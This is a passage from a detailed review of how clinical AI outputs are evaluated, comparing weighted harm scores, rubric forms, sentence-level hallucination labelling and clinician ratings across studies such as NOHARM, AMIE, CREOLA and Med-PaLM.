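Suppose a case has seven appropriate options: one of severe weight (24), two of moderate weight (8 each) and four of mild weight (1 each), for a total of 44. An AI recommends all but the severe one and adds a moderately harmful drug (8). Its recall is 20/44, or 0.45, its precision is 20/28, or 0.71, and its F1 is 0.56. Without weights, all three figures would be 0.86, because the AI recommended six of the seven appropriate options and only one inappropriate one. By contrast, a vital action could earn the same two points as a minor one on the additive checklists in the AI co-clinician study.

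The weights have little to do with how much patients suffer. Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 because models' rankings stayed stable when they varied the weights slightly. That is a good reason to use them for ranking models, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The Kano study's estimates of healthy days lost were much less precise, but they were at least an attempt to measure how much patients suffer.

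### Why omissions dominated

Wu and colleagues tested 20 leading language models and four medical tools that search the literature before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Recommending nothing would have produced such an error in 37% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

Some of these omissions reflect the grading method. The model grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which an AI or a specialist might leave to the patient's own doctor. A list of about 42 options also gives an AI many opportunities to miss something.

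But under the unanimity rule, an omission is severe only if all three physicians considered the action vital, so trivial omissions can't explain the result. If two physicians rate an option 9 and the third rates it 8, leaving it out counts only as moderate. The exact share would change with a different list or a more lenient grader, but it is reasonable to conclude that most severe errors in these answers were omissions.

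The strongest argument for rating options in advance is that the prepared list shows which actions are missing, as a case-specific checklist does, and also records how serious each omission would be.

The specialists' agreement is also easy to overstate. On appropriate and inappropriate options, their three ratings fell within a three-point band 95.5% of the time. That band can include ratings of 7, 8 and 9, which correspond to mild, moderate and severe omissions. The figure therefore shows strong agreement on what to do, but is weaker evidence of agreement on how serious an error would be. However, the three ratings were identical or nearly so in 84% of cases, which suggests reasonable agreement on severity too.

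The score covers only recommendations that match an option on a fixed list, so a dangerous recommendation that none of the eight models or the physicians foresaw might not lower it. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules for linked options, such as equivalent antibiotics, simplify how real treatments depend on one another. Because the cases are written in advance, the method cannot detect a question that an AI failed to ask.

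### What the two methods cost

The 100 NOHARM cases required 12,747 ratings from 29 physicians, or about 127 ratings per case. If each rating took 30 seconds, the ratings would have taken more than 100 hours, not counting the time spent choosing and rewriting the cases, having specialists approve them and merging thousands of options.

Single grades also take a lot of reviewers' time. The Cedars-Sinai reviewers made 684 case reviews. If each took 20 minutes, they spent about 230 hours, and they would have to repeat much of that work to evaluate a new version of the software. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, could reuse their ratings for 45 language models, 101 practising physicians, and 1,000 variants of the cases with changes that should not affect the advice. Specialists would need to revise the ratings only when medical practice changed or an important option was found to be missing.

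Reusing the ratings at this scale requires a model grader because no physician could compare tens of thousands of answers with about 42 options each. In a check on 1,410 judgments, the grader agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78). This supports using the grader to match answers to options, but it does not validate the specialists' ratings, which the grader uses unchanged.

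For a developer comparing many models, rating each possible test and medicine in advance is probably the better choice. A clinic checking last week's patients has no such ratings for them, so an overall grade is more practical, preferably with a required reason and separate boxes for errors of omission and commission.

### Five ways to mishandle a result or a medicine

Both methods judge the advice, so they detect a misread test result only if it changes what the AI recommends. Consider a woman who takes methotrexate once a week for arthritis and now has a urinary infection. Her creatinine, a blood measure that rises as the kidneys fail, is 1.6 mg/dL, up from 0.9 last month. An AI could go wrong in at least five ways:

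| Check | Failure in this case | Closest items on the forms |
|---|---|---|
| Value copied correctly | Reports the creatinine as 1.0 | Multimodal AMIE: findings identified; findings invented |
| Significance understood | Reports 1.6 but calls it normal | Multimodal AMIE: findings identified; use in reasoning |
| Trend or context used | Calls it slightly high and misses the rapid rise | AMIE disease management: recall of earlier visits |
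| Drug and dose right | Chooses a suitable antibiotic at too high a dose for her kidneys | AMIE disease management: appropriate and precise treatment; NOHARM: partial credit |
| Interaction or contraindication noticed | Prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which with methotrexate can dangerously suppress the bone marrow | Drug-safety item lists; NOHARM, if the drug is a listed option |

A reviewer giving a single grade might call any of these "potentially harmful", but the remedies differ. The first may need better document reading, the third access to old records, and the fifth a reliable check of the patient's medicine list.

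### Items for documents and ECGs

The most detailed form for supplied results comes from *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*. Patient actors in its 105 scenarios could upload skin photographs, ECG tracings (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) or documents such as laboratory reports to a chat with AMIE or a physician. Three specialists then rated each consultation. Their items included:

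| What the specialist judged | Scale |
|---|---|
| Whether the doctor identified the clinically relevant findings | 1 (omitted or misreported all the important ones) to 5 (identified all of them correctly) |
| Whether the doctor reported something that was not there | No; yes, but insignificant; yes, and significant |
| Whether the doctor used the material appropriately in later questions and reasoning | Yes or no |
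| Whether the doctor asked for further images or documents when needed | 1 to 5 |
| How accurately the doctor answered the patient's questions about it | Very poor to excellent |

Specialists answered the question about invented findings twice, once for the chat and once for the questionnaire the doctor filled in afterwards. This checks directly for the fault that Shah and colleagues could find only by reviewing recordings and transcripts. The separate item on reasoning is also useful, because a doctor can read out a result correctly and then ignore it.

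The first item is less precise. Its anchors combine "omitted" with "erroneously reported", so a doctor who overlooks the creatinine gets the same mark as one who copies it wrongly. The score also depends on how many important findings the doctor identified, not which ones. A doctor who correctly reports three findings but misses a life-threatening potassium level has identified "most" of them and can score 4 out of 5.

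The study offers some evidence that these items measure something real. AMIE and the physicians were both more accurate in consultations where specialists judged that they used the material appropriately. Both were less accurate when they reported findings that were not there, and the physicians' accuracy fell further. However, the specialists knew the correct diagnosis. Knowing that a doctor's diagnosis was wrong could easily make that doctor's use of an ECG look inappropriate, which would create the same pattern.

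### Items for tests and treatments over several visits

Doctors need more than one result to see a trend. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), each patient actor had three text consultations with AMIE and three with the same physician, with new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment appearing between visits. Specialists rated the plans for 100 scenarios, using a form that included an item on remembering relevant information from earlier visits. That item comes closest to checking whether a doctor noticed a change, but a doctor could remember last month's creatinine and still not recognize that the rise mattered.

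Of the study's 15 measures of plan quality, five cover the overall plan, five the investigations and five the treatments. For investigations and treatments, specialists judged whether the doctor recommended appropriate ones, avoided inappropriate ones, described them precisely enough, followed guidelines and cited those guidelines. The first two measures usefully separate leaving out an appropriate test or treatment from recommending an inappropriate one, as some of the tick boxes on the Penda form did.

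Results from the second visit show why the separate items matter:

| Favourable rating at the second visit | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended appropriate treatments | 85% | 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 90% | 70% |
| Treatments followed guidelines | 91% | 76% |
| Investigations precise enough | 99% | 84% |
| Investigations followed guidelines | 89% | 78% |
| Avoided inappropriate investigations | 79% | 83% |

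All but the last of these differences are statistically significant. Yet when specialists rated the overall appropriateness of the plans at the same visit, they found no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians. The overall rating did not reflect AMIE's advantages on individual items or show that about a fifth of its plans included an inappropriate test.

A precise recommendation can still be wrong. "Methotrexate 15 mg every day" is precise, but patients with arthritis take the drug weekly, and a daily dose could kill them. Reviewers using the form might catch this error under "appropriate treatment", but the form has no separate item for the dose. NOHARM can also be too lenient. An answer with the right drug but a different dose or length of treatment can earn half credit, whether the dose is slightly unusual or ten times too high. The specialists could have listed the dangerous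 dose as a separate harmful option, but they could not list every wrong dose.

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* introduced RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions based on US and British drug references, to test knowledge of medicines separately. A language model drafted the questions, and pharmacists revised them. The answers are easier to mark than a consultation, and pharmacists are better placed than most specialists to interpret a drug reference. But a high score doesn't show that a system will remember to ask patients which medicines they take.

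### Interactions and contraindications

This check needs case-specific items more than the other four do. On a general form, a reviewer may mark both a drug that could kill the patient and one that is merely useless as "inappropriate treatment".

Scoring drug-safety items separately can give credit to dangerous advice. Suppose a woman takes the antidepressant fluoxetine, and her cardiologist suggests flecainide for an irregular heartbeat. A rubric might give one point for recognising that fluoxetine can raise the level of flecainide in the blood and cause a dangerous heart rhythm, and another for advising against starting flecainide. Separating the two has some value, because an AI may avoid the drug for the wrong reason. But an AI that explains the interaction and then prescribes flecainide anyway would earn half marks for an answer that could kill the patient. A better scheme would make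 the correct prescribing decision a condition for passing.

Such cases are also worded in ways that make them easier than real consultations. Many end by asking whether a particular drug is safe, which prompts the AI to look for a problem. A patient with a urinary infection is more likely to ask for something to stop the burning, and may not think to mention the methotrexate she takes once a week for arthritis. In a harder test, a patient actor would reveal the methotrexate only when asked about regular medicines, and graders would check both whether the AI asked and whether its prescription was safe.

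## Reviewing the written note: completeness, accuracy and types of error

The meaning of a note's rating depends on what the reviewer compares the note with. A note can look complete even if the AI never asked about methotrexate, so many studies also give reviewers the conversation.

### Rating each section against the conversation

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of AMIE that interviews patients but leaves all individual advice to a physician. This version, g-AMIE (guardrailed AMIE), takes the history, then drafts a SOAP note and a message to the patient. A SOAP note records what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and examination findings (objective), possible diagnoses (assessment) and the plan. An overseeing physician reads the transcript, note and message on one screen, edits the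 note and message, and either sends the message or requests another consultation.

The researchers adapted their form from QNote, an existing instrument with separate questions for each section of a note. Evaluators score the chief complaint, each part of the SOAP note and the patient message for completeness, accuracy and readability. The anchors for the first two are:

| Score | Completeness | Accuracy |
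|---|---|---|
| 5 | No clinically significant omissions | Every claim grounded in the dialogue |
| 4 | Only omissions that are not clinically significant | Some claims not fully supported, but none harmful |
| 3 | Possibly some clinically significant omissions | Some unsupported claims that might be harmful |
| 2 | Some clinically significant omissions | Some harmful unsupported claims |
| 1 | Many clinically significant omissions | Many harmful unsupported claims |

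Unlike the PACES scales, these scales describe every score, and the scores depend more on the clinical importance of the faults than on their number. A note with one significant omission should score no more than 3, however good the rest of it is.

Under the instructions, evaluators must also rate a note highly if it is a complete record of the dialogue, "even if the dialogue fails to elicit some relevant information". The same rule applies to accuracy and readability.

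The rule prevents a single missed question from lowering the scores for both the history and the note, and it helps a developer see whether the interviewing or the writing needs work. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) restricts its scoring in a similar way because the product it evaluates, Hyperscribe, only documents the encounter and is not responsible for questions the clinician forgets. But g-AMIE asks the questions itself, so the completeness of its note reflects only part of its work.

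One published consultation shows the difference. An actor played a 47-year-old woman with a probable stomach ulcer. When g-AMIE summarised her history and invited corrections, she said her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding, and pointed out that g-AMIE had not asked about this. If she had not mentioned it, the note could have left out the bleeding and still scored 5 for completeness. A clinician who interviewed the same character asked directly about blood and learned that she had also had black stools.

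The g-AMIE transcript also contains an omission that the rule does allow evaluators to penalise. The patient said she took ibuprofen for headaches. Ibuprofen can cause ulcers, but g-AMIE left it out of the summary it gave her. Its plan told her to avoid spicy food and alcohol but did not mention ibuprofen. An evaluator could find this by comparing the plan with the transcript.

### Good notes from incomplete interviews

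The study used 60 scenarios. Actors played each one three times: with g-AMIE, with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and with one of 20 other clinicians (ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants). The clinicians also had to withhold advice during the chat and write a note and message afterwards. Twenty physicians with more experience oversaw the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews. Another 19 physicians then rated the transcripts, as well as the notes before and after editing.

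These evaluators rated g-AMIE's unedited notes significantly higher than the clinicians' notes for completeness, accuracy and readability. Fewer than 1% of its ratings for accuracy and for readability were negative. However, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the ten red flags listed for each scenario, while the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. Vedadi and colleagues caution that a good clinician would not need to ask about all ten, so 64.2% is not necessarily a poor result. Still, given this coverage, the high ratings for the notes are not evidence that the interviews were thorough.

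The clinicians did better than g-AMIE on the objective section, an exception to g-AMIE's lead. g-AMIE often left this section empty, although the actors could report findings such as temperature and blood pressure. Empty objective sections also account for most of the "cannot rate" answers. Failing to ask for a measurement could therefore lead to no score instead of a lower one, as with the opt-out on the original AMIE form.

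The researchers partly addressed this gap with a separate item on whether the note and message were a sufficient record for the patient's later care. One response option is that the dialogue itself is insufficient and the patient needs another consultation. Evaluators judged g-AMIE's record sufficient in 80.0% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% and 75.0% for the two clinician groups. A clinic deciding whether to rely on the notes would learn more from this item than from the completeness score.

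### What the overseeing physicians changed

The overseeing physicians accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Across all three groups, they saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they reviewed. They edited plans most often, and judged that half of g-AMIE's plans needed a clinically significant edit. They commonly added urgent care or further tests and removed confabulations. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians', and the physicians shortened them, often by deleting the reasons for the diagnoses. In the ulcer case, the physician added a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned or the patient saw blood.

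The independent evaluators often disagreed with these edits. The edits improved the completeness of the clinicians' notes more than that of g-AMIE's, but did not clearly improve accuracy or readability. They improved the rating of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios and lowered it in 21.7%. In 43.3% of scenarios, the evaluators thought the physician had not edited the patient message appropriately.

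Some of this may be regression to the mean, since highly rated diagnoses have more room to fall than to rise. The overseeing physicians and the evaluators may also have had different readers in mind. In interviews, the physicians said they had edited notes to suit patients, other clinicians and billing departments, while the form did not specify a clinic or its billing needs. An evaluator who wanted to see the reasoning may give a lower score to a physician who deleted it to save a colleague time.

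Vedadi and colleagues also question whether forms designed for human-written notes still work. They cite a study of the PDQI-9, a widely used nine-item form for note quality, in which raters agreed much less once scribes were helping to write emergency department notes.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* reports a more favourable result for a modified PDQI-9. Two experts scored each note from 97 visits, and their agreement was high on every criterion in three of the five specialties. But the study measured agreement with r<sub>WG</sub>, a lenient statistic that compares the spread of the raters' scores with the spread expected from random scoring. The study counted any value above 0.7 as high, and on a five-point scale the usual formula gives 0.75 to two raters who are always one point apart. Even by this standard, six of the 11 criteria had only moderate agreement in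 cardiology.

### Labelling errors sentence by sentence

Reviewers can instead mark and count each error. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) describe a platform for this, called CREOLA, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They built it for their employer, Tortus AI, and used it to improve the company's GPT-4 prompts for writing notes.

Each of their 18 experiments used 25 consultations, mostly from a public set of mock primary care visits. That produced 450 pairs of transcripts and notes. Two doctors reviewed each pair in both directions:

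1. They checked every sentence of the note for support in the transcript. A sentence without support was a fabrication.
2. They checked every sentence of the transcript for clinical relevance. A relevant sentence that the note did not reflect was an omission.
3. They graded each error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and otherwise as minor.

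The platform highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document, and reviewers explained their labels in free text. A senior clinician with over 20 years of experience settled disagreements. Asgari and colleagues do not report how often the first two reviewers disagreed, so readers cannot tell how much the error rates depend on the senior clinician's judgment.

They divided the 191 fabrications into four types. They call the whole group "hallucinations" and keep the word "fabrication" for the first type:

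| Type | What the note does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Adds information with no basis in the transcript | 82 |
| Negation | Denies a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Context | Mixes in an unrelated topic | 33 |
| Causality | Gives a cause that nobody stated | 20 |

Asgari and colleagues were most concerned about negations, because someone who reads only the note may be unable to tell which version is true. Major fabrications were most common in the plan, where other staff may act on them.

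Of the major omissions, 55% concerned the current problem, 35% the patient's background (including medicines and allergies) and 10% the explanation or plan. Developers can use these subject categories to decide which part of the note needs better instructions.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* had physicians who had been at the visits record only whether each type of error was present in a draft. This is quicker than counting errors, but a draft with five omissions counts the same as a draft with one.

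### Why the two rates need different denominators

The headline results from CREOLA are a fabrication rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They are percentages of different things:

| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Graded major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
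| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Each fabrication is a sentence in the note, so it makes sense to divide the number of fabrications by the number of note sentences. An omitted fact has no sentence in the note, so reviewers can find it only in the transcript. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) does not make this distinction and attributes both its fabrication rate and its omission rate to a review of nearly 13,000 generated sentences. If that were the denominator for both, the omission rate would be 13.2%.

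The difference also affects comparisons between omissions and fabrications. Omissions were a little more than twice as common by rate, but nine times as common by count. Asgari and colleagues rightly say that a fabrication was more likely than an omission to be major. But fabrications were not necessarily the greater danger overall, because the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major fabrications.

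Even with the right denominator, the omission rate depends partly on how much people talk. If a note leaves out four relevant sentences from a 100-sentence consultation, the rate is 4%. If the doctor and patient also exchange 100 sentences about the weather, the rate falls to 2%, although the note is no better. Dividing by the number of clinically relevant sentences would avoid this, but errors per note are easier to compare. Sentences are also an inconsistent unit, because a sentence can contain several facts or only part of one.

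Some published rates have no clear denominator. Vedadi and colleagues give confabulation rates of 12.5% for g-AMIE and 21% and 14.3% for the clinicians, but do not say whether these are percentages of notes, sections or claims.

The pooled CREOLA rates do not describe any one system either, because the 18 experiments included one with notes written by clinicians and another in which GPT-4 revised a note that already contained errors. The results of individual experiments are more useful. When the researchers told GPT-4 to extract a list of facts before writing, major fabrications rose from 4 to 25 per 25 notes and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with an experiment without this step. Across four other experiments, changes to the instructions cut major omissions from 61 to none. Counts can reveal changes like these when most ratings are already close to 5. But the researchers refined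 the instructions on the same consultations, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

### From an error to a grade of harm

For major errors, CREOLA adds a risk assessment based on safety standards for medical devices. Unlike the single grade "potentially harmful" in the Cedars-Sinai study, it rates the likelihood of the error separately from its possible consequence before combining them. The consequence grade depends on the injury and on how many patients it could affect:

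| Possible harm | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity | Major | Catastrophic |
| Severe injury with recovery expected in the short term | Considerable | Major |
| Minor injury with slower recovery | Significant | Considerable |
| Minor injury with recovery expected in the short term | Minor | Significant |

CREOLA therefore uses "major" in two senses. A major *error* is one that might change the patient's care, while major *consequences* include the patient's death. Someone who reads that 44% of fabrications were major could easily assume the second sense.

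The likelihood grades are less convincing. They run from "very low", for errors in fewer than 1% of notes, to "very high", for errors in more than 90%, and the researchers estimated them from sets of 25 notes. One error in 25 notes is a rate of 4%, and a set with no errors is still compatible with a true rate of about 11%, so 25 notes cannot establish that an error is rare. The "medium" grade is also broad, covering rates from 10% to 60%.

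### When error counts and ratings disagree

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on the same records. The study covered 256 patients with acute poisoning at a hospital in Hubei, China. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5.1 wrote the record of the first senior physician's ward round from the earlier notes in each patient's chart. Three senior emergency physicians compared the results with the original physician's record, without knowing who or what had written each one.

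The evaluators scored five aspects of each record from 1 to 5. They also counted omissions and fabrications, using the earlier notes as the reference. In addition, they counted inaccuracies, which were mistakes in handling existing information, such as misattributed laboratory values or wrong dates.

| Mean per record | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the case (1 to 5) | 4.96 | 4.81 | 4.90 |
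| Current diagnosis (1 to 5) | 4.69 | 4.43 | 4.86 |
| Differential diagnosis (1 to 5) | 4.98 | 4.61 | 4.75 |
| Treatment plan (1 to 5) | 4.83 | 4.81 | 4.89 |
| Prognosis (1 to 5) | 4.73 | 4.65 | 4.39 |
| **Total score (out of 25)** | **24.14** | **23.30** | **23.86** |
| Inaccuracies | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Omissions | 1.62 | 1.45 | 0.68 |
| Fabrications | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| **Total errors** | **2.56** | **2.31** | **1.38** |

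DeepSeek had the highest total score but also the most errors, nearly twice as many as the physicians. Its lead came mainly from the differential diagnosis and prognosis, where comprehensive lists score well on the form and the physicians may have written little because they were busy. The physicians did better on the current diagnosis and the treatment plan.

DeepSeek scored slightly higher than the physicians on summarising the case. This item covers physical signs and test results, yet DeepSeek's typical omissions included changes in vital signs and positive findings from abdominal examinations. The scale runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and does not tie a missing finding to a lower score, so a full and orderly summary could apparently make up for the omissions.

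*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a milder case of the same problem. AI notes scored higher than clinicians' notes on the PDQI-9, averaging 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6. They were better organised and more thorough but slightly less accurate, at 4.67 against 4.83 out of 5. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, since there were only 18 pairs of notes, but the total scores don't show it.

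The error counts in the poisoning study also have weaknesses. The reported intraclass correlation of 0.84 measures agreement on total scores, not on error counts. The categories also mix faulty recording with faulty judgment. One "fabrication" was GPT-5.1's order for too low a level of nursing care for a critically ill patient, which is a bad decision rather than an invented fact. In another, DeepSeek attributed a scratch on the arm of a patient with depression to a skin condition that was not in the notes. In CREOLA this would be an error of causality, and it could be serious if the scratch was a sign of self-harm. Inaccuracies form a single category, so the results do not show how many involved laboratory values.

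Zhu and colleagues also rated potential harm from 0 to 7. They report no significant difference in mean harm (*P* = 0.38) but significantly more high-harm records from the models (*P* = 0.02). Neither result matches the published figures. The mean harm scores were 0.82 for DeepSeek, 0.71 for GPT-5.1 and 0.45 for the physicians, which differ significantly given the reported spread. High-harm records numbered eight, five and two respectively, which gives a *P*-value of about 0.16. The data therefore support a higher average potential for harm in the models' records, but there were too few high-harm records to draw a firm conclusion about their frequency.

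### Reading the conversation beside the summary

Reviewers who see both the conversation and the summary can rate them separately, which may reveal faults in the conversation that aren't apparent from a good summary. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. The chatbot gathers some background, explains what to expect, suggests questions for the doctor and writes a summary. The researchers randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to this chatbot or to a control chatbot that used the same model with minimal instructions. The analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 adults.

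Three primary care clinicians reviewed 272 of the completed conversations, with the transcript and the final summary side by side. They rated each stage from 1 to 5 for safety, appropriateness and completeness, and rated the suggested questions and the summary for how well they fitted the patient. The form has separate completeness items for the questions the agent asked and for the summary it wrote:

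| Rated 4 or 5 | Visit-preparation agent | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Background questions sufficiently complete | 74.6% | 63.9% |
| Summary sufficiently complete for the conversation | 93.7% | 85.5% |

The summary item follows the same rule as the g-AMIE form. A reviewer who rated only the summaries would conclude that the agent was nearly always complete, even though about a quarter of its conversations lacked useful questions. Tan and colleagues point out that they did not design the agent to take a full history, so the lower figure is not a serious failing in this setting. The missing questions would matter much more if a doctor relied on the summary as the patient's history.

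The safety item also differs between the background questions and the summary. For the background questions, it covers whether the agent told patients with red-flag symptoms to seek care immediately, and 94.2% of the agent's conversations received a 4 or 5. For the summary, it covers only harmful fabrications, so a missing warning could not lower the score. Every summary scored 5 in the sessions that also had a patient survey.

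Tan and colleagues also calculated how often every stage of a conversation scored at least 4 for completeness. The agent achieved this in 67.2% of conversations and the control in 50.6%. This measure is stricter than an average because a good summary cannot compensate for poor questions.

The absolute figures are probably somewhat too favorable. The clinicians reviewed only completed conversations, and about 42% of all conversations had ended early, some perhaps because the agent was repetitive or unhelpful. Only one clinician rated each conversation, so the study did not measure whether clinicians agreed with each other.

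The correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings was not significantly greater than 0.3 on any item. Tan and colleagues conclude that satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality. That is sensible, but their test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a real but modest correlation would not have counted. Nearly all the clinicians' ratings are also 4 or 5, which leaves little variation to correlate with patients' ratings.

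## One form for any medical answer: from Med-PaLM to OMNI

Forms for clinical notes or care plans each suit one kind of product, so their results are hard to compare with those of other evaluations. Google researchers had earlier written a set of questions general enough for almost any medical answer, and versions of it are still in use.

### The Med-PaLM questions

Med-PaLM was a Google language model adapted to answer the public's medical questions, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) had clinicians judge each answer using a form with 12 questions. The researchers started from an earlier form and added topics that came up in interviews and focus groups with clinicians in the UK, the US and India. Three clinicians then tried the form on the same answers, and the researchers revised the instructions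 until the clinicians' ratings converged.

For the two questions on harm, the rater assumed that someone would act on the answer, then rated how bad the harm could be, from none to death, and separately how likely it was. The severity scale comes from a US system for reporting incidents in health care. Singhal and colleagues warn that it may not be valid for this purpose. The rater has to guess who the patient is and what would happen, which someone reviewing an incident already knows.

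Nine clinicians rated answers to 140 questions, with one clinician per answer. Flan-PaLM is the model from which Google made Med-PaLM.

| Share of answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Missing important content | 47.2% | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| Containing inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
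| Potentially harmful | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

Asking separate questions was useful because Med-PaLM's answers were rated as good as the clinicians' on consensus and harm, but were about 13 times as likely to contain something they shouldn't. Singhal and colleagues suggest that adapting the model to medicine made its answers more detailed, which reduced omissions but made mistakes more likely.

### What changes when answers are side by side

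*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) tested a successor, Med-PaLM 2, in two ways. Physicians rated single answers using the original 12 rubric questions. They also compared pairs of answers to a larger set of 1,066 medical questions, choosing between them on nine points, such as which one "omits more important information".

| | Med-PaLM 2 | Physicians |
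|---|---|---|
| Rated singly: no important content missing | 88.1% | 87.1% |
| Side by side: this answer omits more | 6.3% | 64.0% |
| Rated singly: no possible harm | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Side by side: this answer could do more severe harm | 6.4% | 41.8% |

The remaining pairs were ties. The two sets of questions came from the same sources, so the change of method probably explains most of the contrast. The median Med-PaLM 2 answer was 794 characters long, and the median physician answer was 338. A rater who sees both can count whatever the short answer lacks as an omission, even if the short answer is adequate on its own. The rater may also call one answer more harmful when neither is likely to hurt anybody.

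The raters of single answers seemed to agree well, with a Randolph's kappa above 0.8 on ten of the 12 questions. This version of kappa assumes that chance agreement depends only on the number of answer options, so for a yes/no question it is always 0.5. Two reviewers who agree on 93 of 100 consultations, as in the example at the start of this reference, would score 0.86 instead of Cohen's 0.19. Kappa was lowest, though still above 0.6, for missing content and unnecessary content. These were also among the faults that raters found most often, so they had more chances to disagree. The researchers say that the form has not been formally validated.

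### Eleven items in Rwanda and Kenya

Two studies published in 2026, with several researchers in common, turned these questions into a form with 11 items, each scored from 1 to 5:

| Subject | Med-PaLM, 12 questions | Rwanda and Kenya, 11 items |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Agrees, disagrees, or no consensus exists | Fits guidelines, evidence and expert consensus |
| Comprehension, recall and reasoning | Any sign of correct, and any sign of incorrect (six questions) | One item for each |
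| Unwanted content | Anything the answer shouldn't contain | Unnecessary or unrelated information |
| Missing content | Anything the answer shouldn't omit | Critical information omitted |
| Harm | Extent; likelihood | Extent; likelihood |
| Bias | Wrong or inapplicable for some group | Avoids demographic bias |
| Communication | | Clear, professional and suited to the reader |
| Local context | | Fits the region, culture and resources |

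The item on local context is a clear improvement for these settings, since a correct prescription is no use if the clinic doesn't stock the drug. But the new form is weaker on "unwanted content", which included incorrect statements in the Med-PaLM form and now covers only padding. A reviewer who finds a false statement now has to lower the score for recall or consensus, which also reflects what the answer got right and so can hide the error.

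Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts. Local general practitioners, senior nurses and five language models answered them. Six senior doctors, in two groups of three, then evaluated the answers to a random sample of 524 questions. In each group, two doctors scored independently and met to discuss any scores more than a point apart, while the third supervised. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which a pair could not resolve their differences.

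All five models scored significantly higher than the clinicians. The best, Gemini-2, beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points per item. Rutunda and colleagues write that the evaluators "appeared to favour" structured and comprehensive answers over the clinicians' briefer ones. The general practitioners averaged 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for avoiding omissions. The evaluators also scored all six answers to a question together, so they could easily have compared a short answer with five longer ones, much as the Med-PaLM 2 raters did.

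*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) is a Kenyan study that used 507 scenarios written by nurses. Doctors, more than half with under a year's experience, wrote answers by hand. Six family physicians, working in pairs, rated these answers and those of five models. When two raters differed by one point, the researchers kept the lower score.

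The doctors' median answer was 100 words long, and the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. On omissions, the doctors averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68. On unnecessary information, however, the doctors scored 4.28 and the models 4.25 to 4.35. Mwaniki and colleagues infer that the longer answers contained little more irrelevant material. Alternatively, the raters may have judged relevance sentence by sentence without penalizing total length, which might matter a good deal to a nurse treating a sick child.

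The doctors and the models also had different tasks. The researchers asked the doctors to reply as if advising a nurse, and told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. A doctor could lose marks for leaving out how to give an injection, even if the reason was that any nurse knows how. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the scores do not show that the models would perform better in practice.

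Agreement in the Kenyan study was poor, with weighted kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.55 across the items and sources of answers. Some of the low values reflect items on which nearly every answer scored 5, such as demographic bias, but that can't explain all of them. Every item used a scale from "very poor" to "excellent", including likelihood of harm. A tired reviewer could easily reverse the scale on that item, because "excellent" has to mean that harm is unlikely.

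Fuller anchors might help. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual evaluation of medical language models, describes each score in its version of the consensus question. A 3, for example, means the answer is not clearly wrong but its support is unclear.

Cost is another obstacle. Rutunda and colleagues paid evaluators about $9 per assessment. They estimate that even at a tenth of that price, checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year. They recommend developing automated evaluation, and other researchers have used language models to apply the 11 items.

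### How OMNI came about

A more recent attempt at a general form is OMNI, which Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues published in October 2026 in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. They wanted one form for text, images and video, whether the user is a patient, a clinician or a student. Yang and colleagues doubt that a single standard can be adequate, because the clinical studies in their review focused more on guidelines and logic, while the public health studies focused more on understandability and potential for harm.

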